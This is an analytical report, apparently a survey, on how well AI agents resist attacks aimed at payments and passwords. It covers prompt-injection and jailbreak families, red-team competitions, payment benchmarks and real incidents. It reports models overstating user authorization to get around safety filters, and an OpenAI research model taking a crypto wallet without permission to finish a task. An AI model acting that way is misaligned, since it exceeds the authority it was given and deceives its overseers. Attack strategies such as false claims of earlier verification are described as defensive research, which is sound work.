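| Disguised form or language | Harmful requests look like the ones in safety training | User or third party | Broader training, and checks on the tool call instead of the wording |
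| Gradual pressure | A small step from an accepted request is also acceptable | User | Judging each request against the original rules |
| Splitting a task | Steps that are harmless separately are harmless together | User | Limits and monitoring that cover the whole task and account |
| Automated search | A model that is safe on typical inputs is safe on all of them | User or third party | Training against such attacks, and limits on attempts |
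| Prompt injection | Text the agent reads while working carries the user's authority | Third party | Tracking where instructions come from, and limiting what the agent can do after reading outside content |

### Attacks by the user

False claims of authority are especially useful for getting an AI to handle passwords or payments, because permission is often the only difference between a legitimate request and theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, without an attacker involved, worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

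Role framing works because models have good reasons to write fiction, which may need a convincing thief. The line is clearer for actions, because a payment made as part of a story still moves real money. A check based only on the payee and the amount is unaffected by the story. Disguised wording has a similar limit, because the payment tool needs an ordinary account number and sum before it can send anything, and software can inspect the order at that point. Inspection helps less with stolen data, which an agent may be able to send in a form that a filter doesn't recognize.

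Gradual pressure and task splitting both get around safeguards that look at one step at a time. A limit on each payment, for example, doesn't control the day's total. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against gradual pressure, using automated attackers that read its answers and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of its training. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which could help detect a split task. The reported results cover self-harm and violence, so the safeguard's value against theft is unknown.

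In an automated search, software tries many inputs and keeps those that work. Some methods need access to a model's internal numbers, while others use a second model that sees only the replies. Developers can use the same methods to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play to find vulnerabilities before release. OpenAI then trained Astra to resist such attacks. In OpenAI's tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, Astra refused at high rates, even though half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The prompts concerned biology, violence and hacking, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra handles payments.

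One attack can draw on several families. Training a model against one family doesn't necessarily protect it from the others. Wei and colleagues found, for example, that Claude v1.3 resisted role play but other attacks still worked on it.

### What public taxonomies sort by

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative models, it separates attacks made by the person writing the prompt from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls material that the model reads. It groups manually written jailbreaks, which belong to the first category, by Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

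OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit in the application. Prompt injection comes first in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The list has a separate entry for excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP's later list for agents includes hijacked goals, misused tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. Academic surveys of jailbreaks more often sort them by technique and by the attacker's access. For example, Yi and colleagues' *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) first separates attacks that need access to a model's internals from those that don't.

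NIST and OWASP both treat content from outside the conversation as a distinct route of attack, but they use different terms. OWASP counts a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI likewise calls a prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or the company deploying the model, and "indirect" when the injected instructions come from third-party content. A company's prompt-injection score may therefore cover attacks by users, by third parties or by both.

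Taxonomies of jailbreak techniques were designed mainly for harmful text, where a tester can usually read the output and decide whether the attack worked. A tester can't tell this from a payment record alone, because it doesn't show what the user authorized. The technique also doesn't indicate how large the loss could be, because the same trick might produce a draft email in one agent and a bank transfer in another.

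These taxonomies can also lead companies to the wrong defense. A company that classifies attacks by wording will tend to look for better ways to detect that wording, although an action has to pass through permissions, tools and perhaps a bank before it does harm. OWASP's entry on excessive agency fits agents better because it identifies something the company can change even if it can't predict the next attack.

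### Why prompt injection is a different problem

Refusal training teaches a model to recognize requests it shouldn't carry out. Prompt injection often involves a request that would be fine if the user had made it, such as sending $400 to an account. A model that judges only the content of a request can't tell whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email.

The model has to treat each instruction according to the authority of its source. Model developers usually rank their own instructions first, then those of the company deploying the model, then the user's. Web pages, emails and tool results have no authority of their own. The software around the model can label each piece of text with its source, but the model processes the labels and the text together and still has to be trained to act on the labels.

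The agent needs the invoice's amount and payment details from the plumber's email, so it can't ignore the email entirely. It should use the email as information without obeying it. But a user may tell the agent to follow the instructions in an accountant's message, and the agent then has to judge how much authority the user has given that message. A false account number is harder to handle because it may contain no instruction at all, so an agent that treats the email purely as information can still pay the wrong person.

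Anthropic's tests suggest that resisting injections and refusing harmful requests are largely separate abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. But in coding and computer-use tests without production safeguards, it refused users' malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Anthropic also found it more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model up to that point on an outside injection benchmark, but it was somewhat easier for users to mislead about authorization.

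### The 2025 public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of agents up to that time. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prizes, on a platform operated by the security company Gray Swan. Britain's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored the test. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, each with tools, rules and a forbidden result that participants tried to bring about. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback and could refine their attempts. Automated judges ruled first on each attack, and human experts heard appeals.

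The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The main published success rate, 12.7%, is higher because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The table separates direct attacks, made in conversation with the agent, from indirect attacks, planted in material it read.

| Forbidden result | Overall | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
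| Taking a prohibited action | 15.9% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Revealing confidential information | 17.1% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 8.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | — | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 12.7% | 27.1% | 5.7% |

Prohibited actions were the hardest result to get by asking the agent directly and the easiest to get through planted content, where the success rate was almost nine times as high. The agents seem to have been fairly good at refusing users who asked for something forbidden, but this protected them much less when the instruction came in a document or log file. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so differences in effort and skill may explain part of the gap.

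Every model eventually failed in every kind of task it faced. To compare models more evenly, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the strongest successful attacks as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them against 19 models. A single attack made models break their rules in 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Nearly all the models broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries, and for most of them the rate was close to 100% after 10. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

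Those rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, and a typical email from a stranger would succeed much less often. But proven attacks are easy to reuse. Those that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. A single attack, with only its goal changed, worked in 45–58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models. The most common successful strategies misled the model about where text had come from or whether it had already approved an action. These attacks worked more because the model lost track of who had authority than because it failed to recognize harm.

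More capable models were not much harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and better at most tasks, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Letting models reason for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and made almost no difference to o3-mini. All these models are now old, and later results show that companies can improve robustness considerably when they train for it.

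### DecodingTrust-Agent and the software around the model

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker chose what to plant and where, and learned from failed attempts. The researchers used it to build 3,876 attack tasks, which people then reviewed. A separate set of ordinary tasks measured whether the agents were still useful. The judges checked the state of the simulated service, for instance whether an unauthorized payment had gone through.

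In some of the tests, an honest user gave the agent a legitimate task while a third party planted the attack. In the others, the user was the attacker and could also plant content to help. Attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's development kit when the user was honest (55.7%), and against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the user was the attacker (59.6%). Even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of the tests.

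These agents differed in both model and software, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which have newer replacements. The attacker had developed its attacks against a stand-in agent, so attacks tailored to each product might have succeeded more often. Cruder attacks would have failed more often.

Attacks succeeded much more often when they were placed in tool descriptions and skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task) than in emails, web pages and other content the agent came across while working. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents trust their own tools too much and treat this other content as more external. Installing an add-on may therefore be riskier than letting the agent read an unfamiliar page. OpenClaw was much better than the Google and OpenAI development kits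 at resisting malicious tool descriptions, so software design or the choice of model can reduce this risk.

Agents were relatively good at refusing to produce sexual content or help with weapons. They did worse on data leaks and misuse of privileges, where they had to follow information across several steps to recognize the harm. This would be expected if safety training has concentrated on harmful text. Communication services, such as Gmail and WhatsApp, were also more vulnerable than PayPal and shopping sites, perhaps because agents are more cautious when a task plainly involves money. But an attacker may not need to target the payment service directly if a message can change what the agent does there later.

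Agents built with the Google and OpenAI kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. The researchers think this happens because the agents send several tool calls at once and don't consider the consequences of each. If they are right, making an agent send risky calls one at a time could prevent some of these failures without new training.

In the 2025 competition, planted attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. In the DTap tests, OpenAI's kit, Claude Code and OpenClaw were more vulnerable to direct attacks than to planted ones. Training against injections since 2025 may have narrowed the gap, but DTap's malicious users could also combine their requests with planted content, which gave them an advantage. The two tests' conditions differ too much to tell these explanations apart.

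### How much the newest models have improved

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent ignored planted instructions in 99.5% of synthetic cases when it read web pages as text. But when it used a visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator had scored higher on both, at 80% and 75%. These tests left out the product's other protections, such as filters and confirmations.

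GPT-6 Astra is much harder to attack. In OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, the rate of failure to resist them fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's internal test shows an 18-fold improvement, and the outside test shows about a threefold improvement. Astra learned to resist attacks from GPT-Red, which the internal test also uses, so the model may be best prepared for that style of attack. The outside result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attackers, although it counts 15 attempts and the internal result counts one.

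Anthropic's models have also improved. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on a 19-scenario version of the ART benchmark, a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. However, the benchmark came from a 2025 competition, and near-perfect scores on old attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests.

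The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate for Fable 5 was 2.8%. These rates are lower than Astra's 8.5%, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their results separately and may have used different attacks or safeguards.

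PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* provides a comparison for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). PromptArmor, a security company, based its attacks on ones it had found in real products and placed them in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Attackers aimed to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems without permission.

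| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The fall from Sol to Astra is too large to be chance and agrees with the Gray Swan result. Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5 on this test. Astra's lead over both is well within the margins of error and reverses the order suggested by the two companies' Gray Swan scores, so neither company can safely claim to be more robust. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to favor a difficult test. That matters more for the absolute rates than for comparisons between models.

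### Where they remain weakest

How often attacks on an agent succeed can depend heavily on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a computer through a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A graphical interface shows trusted controls and strangers' text on the same screen, which may make it harder for the model to tell their sources apart.

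Browsers were a weak point for ChatGPT agent but may no longer be one for the best models. Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent tests, a model with a true failure rate of about 2% could still get a perfect score. The result applies to Anthropic's own browser software, and the same model may not do as well in another company's.

Messages from other AI agents are a newer way to attack a model. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board filled with instructions to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so Sol's rate overstates how often the model would follow such instructions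 in normal use.

In the 2026 results, long office tasks still produce some of the highest failure rates for the newest models, and DTap's results suggest that add-ons and messaging were weak points in agents from a few months earlier. Paying a plumber's invoice can involve an email, a browser and a payment tool in one task, so a near-perfect score in browser tests doesn't show that the agent would resist an attack in the email with the payment details.

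## How well do agents guard money when someone tries to take it?

Two tests from autumn 2026 measured how agents respond when someone tries to take money. In APort Vault, users tried to persuade a simulated bank's agent to send money to the wrong place. In Agent Money Benchmark, agents acting for honest users dealt with sellers, some of whom were dishonest. Both tests look at the payments an agent made, so a model gets no credit for refusing in writing after it has transferred the money.

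### How APort Vault worked

The attacks came from a public contest that the company APort ran from March to August 2026, with a $6,500 prize pool. Participants chatted with a payment agent and tried to make it send money to someone its policy didn't allow. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) covers the 4,371 attacks, from 1,128 sessions, that remained after empty entries and a few containing personal information were removed.

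Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received only the attacker's last message in some runs and the whole series in others. Uchibeke tested both versions with and without an authorization check, which compared each transfer with a written policy before any money moved. About 226,000 of the 244,776 planned runs finished.

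The contest had five levels with different payment policies, and Uchibeke replayed each attack only at its original level. The table shows how often the models requested a transfer when they worked without the check.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Attacks | Runs with a transfer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 709 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three approved recipients | 938 | 3.0% |
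| 3 | Up to $500 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 578 | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, with an audit code | 1,293 | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 853 | 25.3% |

The main results come from Levels 2 to 4, where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade all others. Without the check, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 runs. The number of runs differs mainly because three models didn't complete all the longer replays with the check. In the 68,970 cases where the same model faced the same attack in the same format both with and without the check, the models made 105 forbidden transfers without it and none with it.

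Level 5 shows little about how easily attackers can persuade a model, because the agent's instructions told it to call the payment tool and said a guard would intercept the call. In runs without the check, there was no guard, and the models made payments in 24% of them.

### Why a 79.4% request rate isn't a failure rate

The models requested a transfer in 79.4% of runs at Level 4. Every run contained an attack, but participants could ask for a transfer that the rules allowed. The instructions at that level told the agent to process transfers to the approved recipient if they came with a valid audit code. The account history showed earlier payments to that recipient, and a verification tool confirmed the details.

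Only 25 of the 34,972 runs at Level 4 sent money to anyone else. When it was on, the check approved 24,872 of the 24,951 transfers models requested at this level, so nearly all met the written conditions.

The request rates don't show which models are safer either, because a model with a higher rate may just have been more likely to carry out its task. For single messages at Level 4, the rates ranged from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

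Some of these payments may also not have been legitimate, because the participants were trying to trick the agent and nobody judged whether each payment had a valid purpose. If a fraudster persuades an agent to pay an approved supplier for work that never happened, the company loses money but APort Vault records a permitted payment. The true failure rate at Level 4 is therefore at least 0.07%, and the data don't show how much higher it is.

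Level 1 is a better test of the models' own judgment because its policy let them pay anyone. Across models, the share of runs with a request ranged from zero, for GPT-6 Astra, to 42.4%. A filter helped GPT-6 Astra a little by blocking 66 of its runs before the model saw the attack. A check that enforces such a permissive policy gives almost no protection. Gemini 3.5 Flash made a payment in 224 of 709 single-message runs without the check and in 226 with it.

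Participants did far better against the live agent at this level, succeeding in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%), according to an earlier paper, *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026). Participants could adapt to the agent's answers, while a replayed attack stays the same whatever the model replies, so the replays may understate the danger from a persistent attacker. However, the live agent used only one model, which may have been easier to persuade than most of those tested later. The paper contrasts the 74.6% with zero successes in 879 attempts at Level 5, but the policy at that level prohibited every payment, so the contrast mostly shows that a complete ban works.

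### Where the forbidden transfers came from

False claims of authority were the most common type of attack, making up 1,609 of the 4,371 attempts. At Levels 2 to 4, they led to a forbidden transfer in only 18 of 36,551 runs without the check. Uchibeke sorted the attacks with an automatic text search, so the categories are approximate.

A much smaller group of attacks, 103 attempts from eight sessions at Level 2, caused most of the damage. They tried to mislead the model about whether the bank had already verified the recipient. They led to 111 forbidden transfers in the 1,441 runs that used the whole conversation, but one in the 532 runs that used the last message alone. Seven models fell for them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not. The check blocked all of these transfers because it looked up the recipient and ignored claims in the conversation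 about earlier verification.

The false verifications also explain why longer conversations seemed much more dangerous than single messages. Across Levels 2 to 4, whole conversations produced 130 forbidden transfers and single messages produced 10. Without the false verifications, the figures would have been 19 and 9.

The 140 forbidden transfers came from only 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. A different group of equally determined participants could therefore have produced a rate much higher or lower than the overall 0.18%.

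Few attacks worked on several models. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations from Levels 2 to 4, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model. Of those, 33 beat only one, and none beat more than five. Attacks from the 2025 public competition carried over between models more often, perhaps because Zou and colleagues reused only the strongest ones and tested older models. Switching models could protect a company from an attack it knows about, but the new model may be vulnerable to others.

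### How much the zero shows

The check reached zero while letting nearly all payments through. At Levels 2 to 4, 25,370 runs with the check included a successful payment. It denied 187 of 25,640 requested transfers, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't on the list. The models requested transfers about as often with the check as without it, so it worked by blocking forbidden transfers, not by making the models more careful.

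A working check should produce a zero here, because the check and the scoring used the same list of recipients. The result confirms that the software enforced the list no matter how thoroughly an attacker had persuaded the model, although a zero in this many runs still leaves room for a small failure rate. It doesn't show what would happen if someone put the wrong account on the list. Because every run contained an attack, the test also can't show how often the check would block an honest customer.

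Uchibeke designed, ran and analyzed the test, and also founded APort, which develops the check and benefits if models look unreliable without one. Others can verify the main figures, because Uchibeke published the results and scoring code and counted completed transfers instead of relying on AI judges. The choice of test is a bigger concern, because a short list of approved recipients is close to the ideal case for this kind of check.

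### When the seller is dishonest

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models as buyers of financial data. In each of 80 payment tasks, a user asked for a calculation, such as the combined value of two companies, and set a budget for buying the data. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. The payments were tiny, often a tenth of a cent each.

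In 26 of the tasks, the main challenge was adversarial. Sellers might quote more than their listed price, charge twice for the same item or deliver the wrong data, and some payees closely resembled the right one. To pass a task, an agent needed a correct answer, proper payments and an accurate expense report. In the table, a trap is one chance for a seller to cheat the agent. The last two columns cover all 80 tasks.

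| Model | Adversarial tasks passed, of 26 | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Traps that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Beam 1.0 | 16 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 12 | 23.8% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 25.0% | 18.3% |
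| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 32.5% | 28.1% |

Results varied widely, even between models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Sellers tried to charge Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice for the same data on nine occasions each. Opus never paid the second charge, and Sonnet always did. Sonnet had passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting, so an agent that stays within its budget may still fail to notice a dishonest charge.

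Repeat charges were the most effective trap, working in 52 of 108 cases. Inflated quotes worked in a smaller share of cases, 60 of 343, but agents faced them more often. Together, the two accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller cheated an agent.

### A test of judgment more than refusal

In one published task, Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001 and failed. Opus declined, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget, but Sonnet spent less in total, $0.013 compared with Opus's $0.022. The benchmark still counts the duplicate payment as a failure, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether an agent notices that it has already paid.

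A model trained to refuse theft has little reason to refuse here, because the user wants the data and has authorized the agent to buy it. Declining the whole task would also be a failure. The agent has to compare each charge with the listed price and its own receipts. The plumber from the earlier example could exploit the same weakness by sending the $400 invoice twice.

A list of approved recipients wouldn't stop the second payment, because the plumber is on it. Srivastava and Paul (2026) describe this as a general problem in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. A seller can use the correct web address and payment account, deliver the service and still charge too much. In six of the benchmark's 20 kinds of fraud, the seller is who they claim to be. Asking a person to approve every payment may not be practical either. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and one human review cost about a dollar,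 or 143 times as much. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and released fraud-detection software with the benchmark, so they too have an interest in showing that identity checks aren't enough.

An agent could fail a task in Agent Money Benchmark without losing the user's money through a bad payment. Of the 175 failures in 960 runs, 119 included a payment or budget error, while others came from a wrong answer or a faulty expense report. Sonnet failed 19 adversarial tasks but made payment or budget errors in only 12 of all 80 tasks, so at least seven of those 19 failures involved no such error.

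The benchmark's headline measure, wasted spending, is an even less direct measure of theft. GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, $70.8 of every $100, and Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, $21.0. But these figures include the cost of running the model and cover a separate set of 76 research questions, where spending on a partly correct answer counts as partly wasted. Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors. For other models, a single duplicate charge of $0.001 could make the whole cost of a task count as lost.

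Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which developed the benchmark and operates the service through which all the models ran. BlockRun also offers a wallet that lets agents pay for AI models, according to Shyft's *BlockRun Agent Wallet*. The company benefits if customers let agents spend money. That interest could favor a test in which the best models look trustworthy, although it doesn't explain the differences between models. Each model did each task only once, and the results don't show whether an agent that overlooks a tenth of a cent would be equally careless with $400.

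### What the two tests agree on

In both tests, agents sometimes lost track of what had already happened. In APort Vault, the most damaging attacks made models believe that the bank had already verified a recipient. In Agent Money Benchmark, agents paid again for something they had already bought. The facts were available outside the conversation, in the list of recipients or the purchase records. Software that checked those records before each payment could have prevented many of the errors, and both research teams recommend such checks.

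Four models appear in both tests. The false verifications worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which passed 9 and 12 of the adversarial buying tasks. They didn't work on Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which passed 20 and 26. Models that resist one kind of deception may be more likely to resist the other, but four models are too few to establish this.

The tests also show that an agent's skill at its ordinary job is weak evidence that it guards money well. At Level 4 of APort Vault, models readily made payments that met the rules, whatever the user's motives. Sonnet handled budgets perfectly but paid every repeat charge.

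### Why their failure rates can't be compared

In APort Vault, forbidden transfers occurred in 0.18% of the main runs without the check, while in Agent Money Benchmark, GPT-6 Luna made a payment or budget error in 32.5% of its buying tasks. These rates can't be used to compare the danger of dishonest users with that of dishonest sellers, because the two tests count different events. APort Vault counts a payment as forbidden only if the recipient isn't on the list. By that rule, Sonnet's nine repeat payments would not have been failures if the seller was approved. Agent Money Benchmark does count them as failures, even though the agent was allowed to buy from that seller.

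The attacks also reached the models differently. APort Vault replayed old messages, most of which people had written for another model, and many were poor attempts at an attack. In Agent Money Benchmark, the sellers' traps were part of the task, and an agent could meet several in one run.

Even within one test, the failure rate depends on the denominator. The 140 forbidden transfers in APort Vault are 0.18% of all runs but about 0.5% of the runs with a successful payment, and 3% of the attackers' sessions produced at least one. In Agent Money Benchmark, sellers cheated Beam 1.0 in 13.2% of the traps it met, which affected 18.8% of its tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online business, instead measures the share of spending that goes to fraudulent suppliers. It points out that counting only the suppliers an agent contacted would reward an agent that never looked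 for any.

The most useful figure for a company choosing an agent would be the money lost for every $1,000 the agent spends on ordinary business. Neither test measures this, because both contain far more attacks than a normal day's work.

### Losses outside the tests

Agents have also lost real money, sometimes without anyone deceiving them about what they were doing. In February 2026, the trading agent Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of a memecoin, a digital token that people trade mostly because it is popular. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts their value at $441,000. SolanaFloor gives the same figure and reports that the agent had meant to send only about $300 to a stranger who asked for help with medical costs. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000 and says strangers had given them to the agent. Selling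 so many tokens at once could have pushed down the price, so both figures are uncertain.

The stranger's story may have been false, but the stranger asked for only a small donation. The agent gave away everything it held, so most of the loss came from its own error. Training the agent to refuse suspicious requests might have prevented the donation, but a limit on each transfer would have prevented the large loss even if the agent believed the story.

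In May 2026, an attacker used a disguised message on X to trick Grok, the AI model connected to that site, into writing what looked like a payment order. A separate trading agent, Bankrbot, carried it out. The attacker received tokens worth $150,000–$200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* confirms the transfer and traces the problem to Bankrbot treating Grok's text as an instruction to pay. The attacker reportedly returned most of the money (TodayOnChain, *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*).

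Grok wrote a public post, which would normally be harmless. Testing each system separately could have missed the danger, because the loss required Grok to write the payment order and Bankrbot to accept it as authorized. Bankrbot needed evidence beyond the post that the wallet's owner had approved the payment.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission because it needed to pay fees to test an app. The wallet held test-network tokens with little real value. The model took them to finish its task. No attacker had asked it to, and the incident involved no deception or mistaken amount. Neither APort Vault nor Agent Money Benchmark was designed to measure this behavior.

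Users may have trouble recovering money an agent loses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers limit the companies' liability to 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a limit, a business that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, however much the agent lost. The business may also have to rely on the provider's records to prove its claim.

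Hua and colleagues propose that providers set aside money in advance and pay users automatically when records show that an agent broke a specific promise, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. Their system detected a violation in 63.6% of test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents kept clearer records of what users had authorized. It wrongly reported a violation in about 7% of runs without one. The Lobstar Wilde loss would qualify for a payout only if the provider had promised a limit on transfers, since the agent was free to choose whom to pay.

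## How well do agents guard passwords and one-time codes?

A transfer limit can cap what an agent loses in one payment, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen password on another computer for as long as the password works. Agents can fail to protect a credential in three ways. An agent may type a password into the wrong site, such as a fake copy of a plumber's payment page. It may pass on a password it found in a document, perhaps while forwarding emails to an accountant. Or it may keep the password secret but use the access for something the user never intended, such as reading unrelated messages.

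A filter for fake websites won't detect a password in forwarded notes, and a test that only checks for leaks will miss an agent that reads more than it should.

### Typing a password into the wrong site

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on logins to 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and government offices. In one part, the user gave the agent a link and told it to sign in. In another, the user only asked it to sort an inbox, where one message led to a login page. Half of the pages were genuine, and the rest had a warning sign, such as a misspelled address, a certificate warning or an unencrypted connection. A run counted as a leak only if the agent submitted real account details from the test to an unauthorized destination.

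| Model | Leaked when told to sign in | Genuine logins not completed | Leaked while sorting an inbox | Genuine logins not completed while sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
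| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of the phishing cases where the user told it to sign in. In three-quarters of the runs with a sign-in request, the agent got some security help, from general advice to the service's official address. So agents without help would probably do worse than the table suggests.

Agents seem to benefit more from a fact they can check than from general suspicion. Without help, GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9% of cases. When it was given the official address and told to compare it with the link, it leaked in 22.4% and completed 23 percentage points more of the genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures with this help. When the user simply sounded cautious, GPT-5-mini's leaks fell by about as much, but it completed 47 percentage points fewer of the genuine logins.

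Nearly every model missed the unencrypted connection more often than any other warning sign. When told to sign in, Opus 4.8 leaked the password in 90.6% of cases with an unencrypted connection and 9.4% of those with a misspelled address. The address was correct in the unencrypted cases, so the password would have reached the right service, but someone on the network could have read it on the way. That risk is real, but smaller than the risk of sending the password straight to a thief. Without the unencrypted cases, Opus's leak rate would be about 23% instead of 31%.

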